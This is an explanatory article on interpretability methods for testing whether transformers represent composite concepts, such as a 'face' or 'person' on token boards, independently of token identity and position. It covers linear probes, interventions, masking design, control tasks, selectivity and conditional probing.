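# Testing whether neural networks represent composite concepts independently of token identity and position

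## The question and the concepts it needs

Neural networks that process text or images take their input in small units called tokens. In text, a token is a word or part of a word; in an image, it is a square patch. Much of what people want these networks to handle is larger than a token. A phrase spans several words, a face covers many patches, and a person includes a face. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks, have developed ways to test whether a network represents these larger things internally or relies only on individual tokens and their positions.

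A correct prediction doesn't show that a network represents a composite concept, as a toy example illustrates. Ferry, Ching and Kawai (2023) trained small networks to fill in hidden tokens on boards of squares, where each square holds one token from a short numbered list. In *Emergence and Function of Abstract Representations in Self-Supervised Transformers*, they explain these boards using the example of a face. In a three-by-three area, token 3 is in both upper corners as the eyes, token 2 is in the centre as the nose, and token 5 is below it as the mouth. If the nose is hidden, a trained network predicts token 2. The network might represent that these squares belong to a face and that the hidden square is the face's centre. Or it might predict 2 because there is a 3 at the upper left, a 3 at the upper right and a 5 below, without representing a face.

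Both routes give the same answer, so accuracy doesn't show which one a network uses. Accuracy on new boards doesn't help much either. The networks of Ferry and colleagues reconstructed boards that were not in their training data, but a rule about tokens would also work on new boards, as long as the same objects appear on them.

### Inside the network

The networks are transformers, the design behind most current language models. A transformer first replaces each token with an embedding, a list of numbers that training adjusts. The boards of Ferry and colleagues use 21 tokens (ten for backgrounds, ten for objects, and one that marks a hidden square), and each embedding has 64 numbers. Every copy of token 3 starts with the same embedding, and token 3 also occurs in objects other than the face, so that embedding can't contain "face". If a later version of the embedding does contain "face", the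 network's computation added it.

The embeddings then pass through three blocks, each with two steps. The first step, attention, moves information between positions. The network computes a query, a key and a value vector from each embedding. To score how much the square with the eye takes from the square with the mouth, it multiplies the eye's query by the mouth's key entry by entry, sums the products and divides by the square root of the number of entries. The softmax function turns the scores for all the squares into weights that add up to one, and the eye's square receives the weighted sum of the values. The second step, a small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP), transforms each embedding separately.

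Both steps add their result to the embedding and leave the old content in place. Leaving out some rescaling, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write a block as

h′ = h + Attn(h), then h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

where h stands for the embeddings that enter the block. An embedding halfway through can therefore hold "token 3", "part of a face" and "upper left corner" all at once. Most of the experimental difficulty in this subject comes from that overlap.

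Attention scores alone do not take order into account, so a transformer needs to receive position separately. The original design adds a position vector to each embedding at the start. Ferry and colleagues instead kept positions in a separate, fixed table and joined it to the embeddings before every step, so the embeddings did not have to encode position. They still encoded some positional information, since a token's position within its object could be read from the embeddings of hidden tokens for much of the computation.

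Training consists of hiding some tokens and adjusting all of the network's parameters to raise the probability it gives to the correct ones. No label identifies faces, so any representation of "face" is a by-product of learning to predict tokens.

To look for such by-products, researchers record embeddings at a named stage of the computation, such as the output of the second attention step, and train a probe on them without changing the network. A probe is a small classifier, usually a linear one of the form ŷ = g(Wh + b). It multiplies each number in the embedding by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sums into a guess such as "face" or "wheel". If the probe also works on embeddings it was not trained on, they contain the information in an easily accessible form. Researchers prefer linear probes because of the worry, cited in the review *Probing Classifiers* (2021), that a more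 complex probe may infer features the network itself does not use.

An intervention edits the embeddings while the network is running to find out what changes downstream. Some interventions delete information to test whether the output depends on it. If w is the direction along which a probe separates "face" from "wheel", then subtracting (h·w / ‖w‖²)w from an embedding h removes what h contains along that direction. Other interventions copy part of an embedding from a run on a different board, to test whether the copied information is enough to push the output towards a particular answer.

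### Three claims about one concept

Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information identifiable across different contexts. Ferry and colleagues use the word "abstraction" for the corresponding representation in a network, which is shared by inputs that have a feature in common but otherwise differ. Someone who reports that a network represents "face" independently of tokens and position may be making any of three claims.

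The weakest claim is that "face" is readable across tokens. This means that a probe trained on, for example, the embeddings of eye tokens also detects the face from the embedding of the mouth, wherever the face is on the board. The same probe has to work for both, because if "face" needed one probe at the eyes and another at the mouth, the network would hold the information in each token but not in a shared form.

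A stronger claim is that the network uses the concept "face" to make its prediction. If so, replacing "face" with "wheel" in the embedding of the hidden nose should change the prediction from token 2 to the token at the centre of a wheel.

The last claim is that the network builds larger concepts from smaller composite ones. If some boards show a person, made up of a face, a torso and legs, the network would compute "person" from "face" and "torso", without going back to the individual eyes and buttons.

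A network can encode "face" without using it. The attention step may add information about the face to each of the face's tokens while the network still predicts the nose from the rule about 3s and 5s. Ferry and colleagues used probes to identify which object a token belonged to, with near-perfect accuracy from the first attention step onward, but they warned that such representations might be by-products with no role in the computation.

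Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found an example of this in a vision transformer trained to count black shapes on a white grid. They copied embeddings between runs on images with different counts. In the final layers, probes recovered the count from the shapes' embeddings with more than 90% accuracy, yet copying those embeddings into another run did not change the model's answer. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a similar gap in the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, using a probe that separates true statements from false ones. Removing features that both the probe and the model relied on flipped the model's output up to 27% of the time, compared with 6% for an equal number of features that only the probe relied on and 1% for random features.

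The counting network also produced the reverse case. In its middle layers, probes recovered the count poorly from the shapes' embeddings. But when Huang and Chang copied a shape's embedding from an image with two shapes onto the same shape in an image with one, the answer changed from 1 to 2. So information doesn't have to be readable, at least by a linear probe, for the network to use it. With three or four shapes in the source image, though, copying often raised the answer without reaching the right count, so the embeddings probably carried some ingredient of the count rather than the count itself.

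Barez and colleagues point out that if deleting information from one place leaves the output unchanged, the network may still use that information, because it may hold a second copy elsewhere. For example, if all four of the face's tokens encode "face", deleting it from one of them may not change the output.

Finally, a network may use "face" without building "person" from it. It could use "face" to fill in hidden noses, but separately recognise the person from a particular eye token together with a particular button token. Swapping "face" for "wheel" would then change the nose but not "person", so we can't tell from an experiment on noses how the network computes "person".

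### The hierarchical and flat hypotheses

The idea that a network should represent wholes through their parts predates these experiments. Hinton (2021), in *How to represent part-whole hierarchies in a neural network*, describes an image location that has embeddings for a nostril, a nose, a face and a person at once. Every image has a different tree of parts, and a network cannot set aside a new group of neurons for each node of each tree. Hinton therefore proposed representing each node by an island of nearly identical vectors. Whether something counts as a part or a whole depends on the level, since a nose contains nostrils but is itself part of a face. *Modern GLOM* (2026), which develops this proposal, decodes a path of five such levels for each pixel of a face.

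Hinton designed an architecture to have this structure. Ferry and colleagues asked whether an ordinary transformer develops a similar structure through training alone, and they compared two hypotheses. Under the hierarchical hypothesis, the network computes the composite concept ("person") from the part concepts ("face", "torso"). Under the flat hypothesis, it computes the composite concept directly from token information, whether or not it also has the part concepts.

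Researchers can distinguish the two by editing the embeddings of the visible parts just before "person" appears in the network. Ferry and colleagues made three such edits. To erase token detail, they replaced each embedding with the average over many tokens of the same object, which they call a prototype.

| Edit just before "person" appears | If hierarchical | If flat |
|---|---|---|
| Erase token detail, keep "face" and "torso" | "person" still forms | "person" fails to form |
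| Erase "face" and "torso", keep token detail | "person" fails to form | "person" still forms |
| Erase token detail and put "wheel" in place of "face" | "person" fails to form, or another whole does | "person" fails to form |

The edit with the wheel is a control for leaks and does not separate the hypotheses. Information about the person might survive somewhere the edit does not reach, such as the embeddings of hidden tokens. "Person" would then form after the erasure for reasons unrelated to "face". If so, it should also form when the parts are wrong.

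If "person" is already present in the embeddings when the edit happens, its survival doesn't show where it came from. The experimenter intervenes on the parts and then reads "person" with a probe later in the network, so a positive result shows what "person" depends on. Showing that the network uses "person" takes a separate intervention. The table describes the pure cases, but a real network could also follow both routes, in which case either erasure would leave "person" weakened and still readable.

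Language models might likewise answer questions that chain two facts in either of two ways. Asked for the birthplace of a novel's author, a model might first retrieve the author and then the birthplace, or it might have stored a direct link from novel to birthplace. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) reports that models trained on such chains look up the intermediate entities one after another across the layers, and tests this with probes and with interventions that change a single intermediate entity. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) locates the intermediate entity at layer 5 of its model, at the word for the first relation ("author"). The parallel with composite concepts is only partial, since an author isn't part of a birthplace, but an intermediate step can be tested the same way in both cases, by changing it while holding the rest fixed and checking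 whether the end result changes accordingly.

### What "compositional" means here

People often call a network compositional if it behaves as the hierarchical hypothesis predicts, but they also use the word more loosely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004) gives the traditional principle for language, that an expression's structure and the meanings of its parts determine the meaning of the whole. *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality* (2024) objects that this principle is too permissive for a network's activations, because any function from parts to whole satisfies it, and argues that compositionality should be a matter of degree. The boards support this objection because, when every object has fixed tokens, the parts and their places determine every token in the figure. Whatever a flat network computes from those tokens is then also a function of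 the parts, so the flat network counts as compositional.

The hierarchical hypothesis more closely resembles a stricter version of the principle, called local compositionality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes local from global compositionality with the sentence "book thieves steal". If "book thieves" and "biblioklepts" mean the same, local compositionality requires "biblioklepts steal" to mean the same as "book thieves steal", since only the immediate parts count. Global compositionality allows a difference, because the words inside "book thieves" may still matter. Similarly, if a network represents a face with open eyes and a face with closed eyes in the same way, and builds "person" only from that representation, both faces must lead to the same "person". A flat network doesn't have this constraint.

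*Break It Down* (2023) concerns another property, the independence of two features of one thing. By its definition, a system represents "blue circle" compositionally if it can represent "blue" independently of "circle" and vice versa. A network could represent "face" independently of "upper left corner" in this sense and still assemble "person" from raw tokens.

The table leaves open a question about structure, the other half of the traditional principle. Some wholes, such as the value of a bag of coins, depend only on which parts are present, while others also depend on how the parts are arranged. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) uses pairs of images made from the same 16 square patches, arranged to show, for instance, a wolf in one image and an elephant in the other. A model scores on a pair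 only if it names both images correctly, which happens by chance less than 2% of the time. Two transformers of the same size, one trained with category labels and the other on images matched with text, correctly classified 76% and 75% of ordinary photographs but scored 24% and 78% on the pairs. Accuracy at recognizing objects is evidently a poor guide to whether a model takes account of arrangement.

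The same doubt applies to the face on the board. Shuffling its tokens doesn't change the token histogram, the count of how often each token occurs (two 3s, one 2 and one 5). If no other object has that histogram, a probe can identify the face by counting tokens, regardless of where the eyes are. *Faces in Things, Faces in Nothing* (2026) controls for this in photographs by cutting a face-like region into an eight-by-eight grid and shuffling the tiles, which keeps the colours and local texture but breaks the arrangement.

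Erasing token detail doesn't resolve the question one level up, for the concept "person". Averaging the face's embeddings removes the difference between its eye tokens and its mouth token, but in the networks of Ferry and colleagues, the separate table still supplies the position of every square. The network can therefore still compute that the face is above the torso. If it still represents "person" after the averaging, it may be using that arrangement, or only the presence of both a face and a torso on the board.

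## Building inputs in which concept, token and position vary separately

An experimenter can tell "face" apart from "token 3" or "upper left corner" only if they vary separately in the inputs. Each token should therefore occur in several objects, each object should contain several tokens, and both should appear in many positions on the board.

The table compares two ways of building a face and a wheel from four tokens. In the middle column, each token appears in only one object. In the right column, both objects use all four tokens equally often but arrange them differently.

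| Token | Occurs in (tokens not shared) | Occurs in (tokens shared) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | face | face, wheel |
| 3 | face | face, wheel |
| 5 | wheel | face, wheel |
| 7 | wheel | face, wheel |
| Correct guesses of the object from one token | 100% | 50% |

Statisticians would call the first design nested and the second crossed. *Nested Designs* explains that one factor is crossed with another if each of its levels appears at every level of the other. In the nested design, a probe would detect "face" from the embeddings of tokens 2 and 3 before the network had computed anything, so we couldn't tell whether it had found a concept or a list of tokens. Interventions would be ambiguous too, because swapping "face" for "wheel" would also swap one set of tokens for another.

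In the boards of Ferry and colleagues, background tokens never occur in objects, so a token's identity alone separates background from object. In the trained networks, the initial embeddings of background tokens were already more similar to each other than to those of object tokens. Object tokens occur in several objects, and their initial embeddings were not yet grouped by object.

The rest of the rule prevents similar mistakes. If an object consisted of a single repeated token, the object and the token could not vary separately. If the face always occupied the same squares, a probe could identify it from position alone.

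This kind of control is harder with natural text than on artificial boards, where the experimenter can count exactly how often each token occurs in each object. *What are They Thinking?* (2026) describes datasets, built to avoid accidental patterns that give away the label, for training concept probes on language models. One language model wrote all the examples from the same prompt, but the paper acknowledges that subtle patterns may remain.

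### The boards

Ferry and colleagues fix a set of objects for each dataset before training. The smallest are ten root objects, each a three-by-three grid of tokens. (The face with four tokens is a simplified illustration.) They draw each root object's tokens at random from the ten object tokens and allow repeats, so a token can appear more than once in an object and in more than one object.

The design rule therefore holds by a wide margin, though only by chance. On average, an object contains about six different tokens, and a token occurs in about six of the ten objects. Someone who knew all the objects but saw only one token could name the right object about 27% of the time, compared with 10% for blind guessing. Ferry's team found near-perfect probe accuracies, so the probes must use more than the token's own identity.

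Arrangement does not vary separately from token content, though. Two objects drawn this way almost never have the same token counts, so the counts alone would usually be enough to identify an object. To separate arrangement from content, a dataset would need pairs of objects with the same nine tokens arranged differently.

A composite object, the equivalent of the person, consists of four root objects in a two-by-two grid, and each dataset has five composites. Random assignment works less well here. Ten root objects fill twenty places, so a root object occurs in two composites on average, but at least a quarter of them can be expected to occur in exactly one. This is the same problem as in the middle column of the table, one level up. A root object that occurs in only one composite identifies it without the other three, so an apparent representation of the whole might be a relabelled representation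 of one part.

To make a board, Ferry and colleagues fill it with a randomly chosen background token, then place one root object, two root objects or a composite on top, again at random. They then replace some of the tokens with one that marks a hidden square. The boards have eight or ten squares on a side.

On the smaller board, a root object has 36 possible positions. A composite, which is six squares wide, has only nine, and it always covers the 16 squares in the middle of the board. Position still doesn't indicate which composite is present, since all five can occupy the same nine places, but it partly indicates where in the composite a token sits. For example, the upper left corner of the board can only hold a token from the composite's upper left part.

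These objects always have the same tokens in the same places. Members of real categories vary more, so Ferry and colleagues also made a version with "fuzzy" objects, in which certain squares can hold any of several tokens. For example, each time the face appears, its eyes might be randomly set to open (token 3) or closed (token 1). Researchers can then train a probe on faces with one set of tokens and test it on faces with the other.

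The Random Hierarchy Model uses a stricter form of this idea. It is a family of artificial languages that Korchinski, Favero and Wyart (2026) use in *Learn from your own latents and not from tokens* to study how much data a network needs. Every symbol can expand into m different tuples of symbols from the level below, and no two symbols share a tuple. In one example, the symbol *a* expands into (0,0,0) or (1,0,1). The paper calls these tuples synonyms because swapping one for the other changes nothing at higher levels. A network that represents *a* independently of token identity should therefore treat both tuples alike.

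### The network and its separate table of positions

The network uses 64-number embeddings and three blocks, each with two attention heads (attention computations that run in parallel). Ferry and colleagues tried one to six blocks, one to eight heads and embeddings of 32 to 128 numbers, and chose this size because they wanted a network small enough to analyse that could still do the task.

A board counted as correct only if the network got every token right. On boards outside the training set, the median accuracy over at least three runs was 90.7%. It was 100% for boards with a single root object and 91.2% for boards with two. The largest network tested did only slightly better, at 95.7% overall.

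The separate table of positions is a matrix P with a row of 32 numbers for each square. Training sets these numbers, but nothing changes them while the network processes a board. If Z stands for the embeddings that enter a block, the block computes

Y = Z + attn([ln(Z), P]), then Z′ = Y + mlp([ln(Y), P])

where ln rescales the embeddings and the square brackets join each embedding to the row for its square. Each step reads 96 numbers per square but only writes to the 64 in the embedding.

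Ferry and colleagues kept positions separate because they expected fewer confounds, and embeddings that would be easier to interpret and edit.

The drawback is that no edit to the embeddings can remove a token's position on the board, because the next step reads P again. An edit can only remove positional information that the network itself has written into the embeddings, such as a token's place within its object. But P is the same for every board, so it can't carry information about which objects are present.

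That safeguard depends on P staying fixed. In *Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders*, Lequeu, Barboule and Piwowarski (2026) trained a text model that also keeps position and content apart, with 48 numbers for position and 720 for content, but each layer updates both. The positional part gradually picked up the structure of the document, as tokens from the same sentence formed clusters that grew more distinct in deeper layers. Editing only the content part would leave these clusters in place, so a composite concept could survive the edit through the positional part, which cannot happen in Ferry's networks.

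Rotary encoding, common in current language models, rotates the queries and keys by an amount that depends on position. Lequeu and colleagues describe position as entering only during attention and leaving no lasting trace in the embeddings, so editing the embeddings does not remove it. The original transformer instead adds position vectors to the embeddings at the start, so averaging over tokens at many positions would blur both position and token identity.

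### Why whole objects have to be hidden

A network doesn't learn every concept in its inputs, even if the inputs follow the design rule. Ferry and colleagues trained some networks on boards with scattered hidden tokens only. For others, they also used patch masking, which randomly hides an entire root object within a composite. They then showed boards with one composite each to both kinds of network. Half of these boards had a single hidden token, and half had a hidden root object.

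Linear probes could not decode the composite from the embeddings of networks trained only with scattered masking, and these networks did not use the rest of the composite to fill in a missing root object. Probes could decode the composite in networks trained with patch masking, most clearly from the masked tokens of a root object that was missing entirely. They did poorly on visible tokens throughout these networks. All later experiments on composites therefore use networks trained with patch masking and boards with one of the four parts missing.

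The reason lies in the prediction task. Let t be a hidden token, r the root object it belongs to, q its place in that object and c the composite. Since r and q together determine t,

p(t | r, q, c) = p(t | r, q).

If only a few of the face's tokens are missing, the remaining ones identify the face. The information that it belongs to a person can't improve the prediction, so training doesn't reward the network for representing "person". If the whole face is missing, r is unknown, but the torso and legs can still identify the person, and the person together with the location of the gap determines the face.

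Scattered masking almost never hides an entire root object. If each token independently has a 25% chance of being hidden, all nine tokens of a given root object are hidden in about one in 262,000 boards.

The same reasoning explains why visible tokens don't need to encode the composite, since their embeddings contain the answer from the start. It also explains why networks can learn root objects without patch masking, since hiding single tokens is enough to make "face" useful. Ferry and colleagues found that networks trained without any composites still developed clear representations of root objects.

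Kong, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Masked Autoencoders via Hierarchical Latent Variable Models*, prove a more general result for networks that reconstruct hidden parts of images. They model an image as generated by a hierarchy of variables, with high-level ones for content and low-level ones for details such as texture. Under their assumptions, which include that each generating step is invertible, the network recovers the smallest set of variables that accounts for everything the visible and hidden parts share. If the mask covers only some of what a high-level variable produces, that set includes lower-level variables and the network fails to learn the high-level one. Hiding too much has the same effect, because too little remains visible to infer the high-level variable. In their experiments, networks trained with 90% of the image hidden learned representations similar to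 those of networks trained with 10% hidden.

Scattered masking can be informative about larger structures. In *How Transformers Learn Structured Data*, Garnier-Brun, Mézard and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to fill in hidden symbols in sequences generated from a four-level tree, and the networks learned the levels one after another, starting with the shortest-range patterns. The difference from Ferry's boards probably comes from how rigid the objects are. The rest of the root object determines a hidden token on Ferry's boards, whereas a symbol's immediate neighbour in the tree sequences only narrows down what it can be, so wider context still improves the guess.

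Even when higher levels help, each helps less than the one below it. For the Random Hierarchy Model, Korchinski and colleagues calculate that learning level ℓ by predicting single tokens takes roughly v·m^(ℓ+2) examples, where v is the number of symbols at each level. Each further level therefore requires m times as much data.

The same problem occurs in training larger models. Levine, Lenz and colleagues (2020) showed in *PMI-Masking* that when training hides words at random, language models such as BERT can do well by relying on "shallow local signals". They instead hid whole sequences of words that tend to occur together, and matched the performance of earlier masking methods in half the training time.

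Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *JEPA Learns What the Mask Leaves Unrecoverable*, hid the same number of image patches in different shapes during training, then trained linear probes to classify the images. The probes reached 40.8% accuracy when the hidden patches were scattered and 64.3% when they formed four large blocks. Horizontal strips one patch tall gave only 40.3%, although they are as contiguous as blocks and cover the same area. Accuracy apparently depends on whether nearby visible patches are enough to fill the gap, as they are for a thin strip.

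Those networks predicted their own representations of the hidden patches. When Xie and Alanwar had networks predict pixels instead, the advantage of masking blocks rather than scattered patches shrank from more than 23 points to less than five. Ferry's networks predict fixed tokens, which is closer to predicting pixels, yet on the boards the kind of masking determined whether the composite concept appeared at all. An effect this large probably depends on objects whose tokens never vary, so there is little reason to expect it in photographs.

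An experimenter can check before training whether representing a concept would help a network predict the target tokens. In *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale*, Rohweder, Dutta and Gurevych (2026) generated sequences of several segments, with one variable for the whole sequence and another for each segment. They rejected any version of the dataset in which evidence from other segments lowered the uncertainty about the target tokens by less than 0.08 nats (about 0.12 bits). For composites on boards with scattered masking, the corresponding reduction would be close to zero.

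Rohweder and colleagues also built a flat dataset with the same segments, vocabulary and surface statistics but no variable for the whole sequence, and trained an identical network on it for comparison. An equivalent dataset for Ferry's boards would still show root objects in groups of four but draw a new group each time. No composite would recur, so a probe for composites should find only information about the parts.

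## Probing for a concept across changed tokens and positions

If the face and the wheel share their tokens and appear all over the board, a probe can test whether the network encodes the object in a form that doesn't depend on token or position. The experimenter runs the network on many boards, records the embeddings at one stage and labels each with its object. The experimenter then sets aside every embedding of one kind, such as all tokens from the upper left corner of their object, or all faces with closed eyes, trains the probe on the rest and tests it on the ones set aside. If the probe classifies those correctly, the same direction separates "face" from "wheel" in both groups.

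The probe's accuracy should be compared with chance, which is 10% for ten equally common objects, and with the accuracy of a probe on the input embeddings, which shows how well the token alone predicts the object. The embedding probe reaches about 27% on the boards of Ferry and colleagues, so any accuracy above this has to come from the network's computation.

Neuroscientists run the same test on brain recordings and call the result cross-condition generalization performance. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (Zeng and Wang, 2026) applied it to a task in which a model learns from feedback whether each of four made-up words calls for "left" or "right". Occasionally a hidden context changes and all the correct answers flip. Context, response and outcome each have two values, giving eight conditions, which can be divided into two groups of four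 in 35 ways. A linear probe can usually separate eight points in any of these ways if the space has enough dimensions, so high accuracy on familiar conditions is weak evidence of which features the model represents. A probe for context is much less likely to work by accident on combinations of response and outcome that were missing from its training.

Zeng and Wang also measured whether the direction that encodes a feature stays parallel across conditions. For the boards, this would mean finding the direction from the average wheel embedding to the average face embedding, once for corner tokens and once for central tokens, and comparing the two. In their experiments, training models on sequences from the task made the directions about 33% more parallel and raised cross-condition performance by about 13%.

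In *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognise patterns such as ABBA from sequences like "cat dog dog cat", then tested them on sequences like "oil pig pig oil", which used none of the training words. The probes transferred best in the middle layers, roughly where probes of the same design became worse at identifying a visible word.

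### Why ordinary held-out accuracy is not enough

Most probing experiments split the data at random, which puts the same tokens in both the training and the test set. A probe can then do well by memorising which label goes with which token. For example, *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) points out that a probe could learn to map the embedding of "walk" to "verb" without using any grammatical knowledge in the model. Since most words have one usual part of speech, this mapping also works on new sentences.

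Putting different tokens in the training and test sets helps, but near-copies of a word can still end up in both. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) trains probes to sort a language model's vocabulary into categories of meaning. "Dog", "dog" and "dog" with a space in front are separate vocabulary entries, so a random split can put one in the training set and another in the test set. The paper therefore repeats the analysis with all forms of a word in the same set.

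Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed measuring how much a probe can memorise. Their control task gives each word v in the vocabulary a random label C(v), which stays the same wherever the word occurs. For a sentence x₁, …, x_T the correct answers are

f_control(x₁, …, x_T) = (C(x₁), …, C(x_T))

No grammatical knowledge helps here, since the labels are arbitrary. The probe has to recognise each word and recall its label. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as

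selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

They tested this on ELMo, a 2018 language model with two layers that take context into account. The real task was part-of-speech tagging, with 45 possible labels.

| Probe and embeddings | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units, first layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
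| MLP with 10 hidden units, first layer | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |
| Linear, second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
| Linear, untrained network | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |

The first two probes are almost equally accurate on parts of speech, but the larger one can also learn nearly any arbitrary assignment of labels to words, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about what ELMo represents. Shrinking its hidden layer to ten units barely reduced its accuracy and made it much more selective. Dropout, the most popular method for regularizing such probes at the time, did not reliably improve selectivity.

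The table also complicates comparisons between layers. Probes for part of speech are slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, and earlier studies concluded that the first layer represents parts of speech better. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes may instead do better there because the first layer is closer to the input, which makes it easier to identify the word and use it as a clue. Even on an untrained network, which has learned nothing about grammar from context, probes come within a percentage point of their raw accuracy on the trained one.

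Selectivity has its own problem, because control accuracy depends on the embeddings as well as the probe. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probe scored 74.48% on random labels, only 19.80 points below its part-of-speech score. This small gap made it the least selective probe in the comparison by Hewitt and Liang's measure, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that embeddings can't help a probe predict random labels, since an embedding that makes the word easy to identify also makes the control task easier.

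On the boards, this problem would make the control task useless. There are only ten object tokens, and a linear probe with 64 inputs can learn ten arbitrary labels perfectly wherever the token is easy to decode. Control accuracy would then be 100% and selectivity at most zero, even if the network represented every object perfectly. Memorisation is not much of a risk on the boards anyway, because no rule that maps single tokens to objects exceeds about 27% accuracy. Control tasks are most useful for natural language, where experimenters can't distribute words evenly across labels.

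Barez and colleagues present selectivity as the standard response to the worry that a probe's accuracy reflects its own capacity. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) used it in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* to track 12 concepts through the training of two language models. Some of these concepts depend on two or three consecutive words, such as how likely a word is after the previous one. For these, they gave random labels to whole pairs or triples, since a probe could memorise those as well as single words.

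Shuffling labels is a different control, and what it rules out depends on how the labels are shuffled. *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction* (2026) reports that probes identified the shape associated with a noun in 99.2% of cases, against 11.5% after the labels were shuffled. If every noun keeps one random label, a probe can still succeed by recognising nouns it has seen, so a low score is evidence against memorising. If different occurrences of a noun get different labels, no probe can succeed, so a low score doesn't show whether the probe could memorise nouns.

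### Measuring what context adds to the token

Subtracting the accuracy of a probe on the input embeddings from that of a probe on a later layer can also mislead. Suppose the later layer encodes the part of speech only for words like "walk", which can be a noun or a verb, and discards it for words with only one possible part of speech. Such ambiguity is fairly rare, so the probe on this layer would score worse than the probe on the input embeddings. The difference would be negative even though the layer contains exactly the information that the network computed from context.

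Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, avoid this by giving the input embedding to both probes. If B is the input embedding, h the embedding under study and Perf the performance of a probe, the two methods compute

baselined: Perf(h) − Perf(B)

conditional: Perf([B, h]) − Perf([B, 0])

where the square brackets join two vectors and 0 is a vector of zeros. In the conditional version, h only has to supply what B lacks, so it loses nothing by leaving out what the token already gives away.

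When performance is measured by how much probability the probe gives the correct label, the conditional score estimates

I_V(h → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, h)

Here Y is the label, V is a family of probes, such as all linear ones, and H_V is the uncertainty about Y that remains with the best probe in that family. We restrict the family because an unlimited probe could do all the computation itself. Hewitt and colleagues compare an encrypted document with the original. Both contain the same information about the topic in principle, but a reader without the key can use only the original. Likewise, the raw tokens of a board already determine which object is on it, and the network contributes by making that object easy to read from a single embedding.

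In ELMo, the baselined score for parts of speech fell from 0.20 bits in the first layer to 0.16 in the second, while the conditional score fell only from 0.22 to 0.20. In RoBERTa, a twelve-layer transformer, information about parts of speech seemed to fade in later layers, but conditional probing showed that the network lost only what was already available from the input embedding and kept what it had added from context. For named entities and sentiment, conditional probing showed the same trend across layers as baselined probing.

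The two methods should give nearly the same results on the boards, since a single token reveals so little about its object. But neither method tests whether the probe works on tokens that were absent from its training data. Researchers have used nonsense words to test this for text.

### Nonsense words

Noam Chomsky's sentence "Colourless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical but meaningless. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, extended this idea with "Jabberwocky sentences", named after Lewis Carroll's poem. They started with English sentences annotated with parse trees, which link each word to the words it depends on. They replaced many of the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with invented words in the same grammatical form, chosen from a set of 1,361. The trees stayed the same, so a probe that had learned to read syntax from the embeddings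 should have done just as well on the new sentences.

They trained two kinds of probe on ordinary sentences and tested them on both versions. Performance fell for every probe on BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa. The first kind, which predicts the links of the tree, found 15.4 percentage points fewer links on average. BERT still beat a baseline of context-free word embeddings plus positions by 20.4 points, so much of the signal remained.

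The second kind predicts how many links separate each pair of words, and its score is the correlation between the predicted and true distances. One baseline always gives the most common tree for a sentence of that length. BERT's lead over this baseline shrank from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 scored 0.580, slightly worse than the 0.584 for linking every word to its neighbour.

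Hall Maudslay and Cotterell conclude that the probes relied partly on meaning, but not that the models lack syntax. The probes were trained only on ordinary sentences and might have learned to use clues from meaning because these were available. A fairer test would also train them on nonsense, but this would have required more invented words than the researchers had.

A probe could also score poorly on invented words because the words themselves are unfamiliar to the model, a problem that new arrangements of familiar tokens don't have. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2025) found that a word's predictability in context hardly affected probes for syntax. Low predictability is therefore not enough to explain the drop in score, though strange spellings might be. Fuzzy objects on the boards avoid this difficulty because the network has seen both versions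 of each object during training.

*Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models* (2025) uses nonsense words to test whether neurons that matter for grammatical English respond to grammar or just to familiar text. The researchers replaced every English word with a fixed invented one and found that the neurons that mattered for the two versions overlapped substantially.

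### Position as a shortcut

Simply linking neighbouring words can beat GPT-2, which suggests that a probe could gain a lot from position. Diego-Simón and colleagues tested this by adding adverbs between a subject and its verb, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves". The grammatical link between "mouse" and "moves" is unchanged, but a distance of three words lowered the probes' accuracy by about 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. The probes had evidently learned to favour words that are close together.

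Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, adapted control tasks to this problem. They had language models reason step by step, then copied embeddings from the reasoning, one at a time, into a run where the model had to answer immediately. Some embeddings led to the correct answer and others didn't, and they used a probe to tell the two kinds apart. Embeddings from early in the reasoning led to the correct answer more often, so a probe could do fairly well just by detecting how early an embedding came.

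Two controls measured how much of the probe's performance position could explain. The first gives all embeddings at the same position one random label, which a probe can learn only by recognising positions. The second shuffles the real labels among embeddings at the same position, so each position keeps its success rate but nothing else predicts the label. A probe's score is the probability that it ranks a random successful embedding above a random unsuccessful one, so 0.5 is chance. For Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over 25 tasks, the real probe scored 0.836, the first control 0.615 and the second 0.552, so position explains only a small part of the result.

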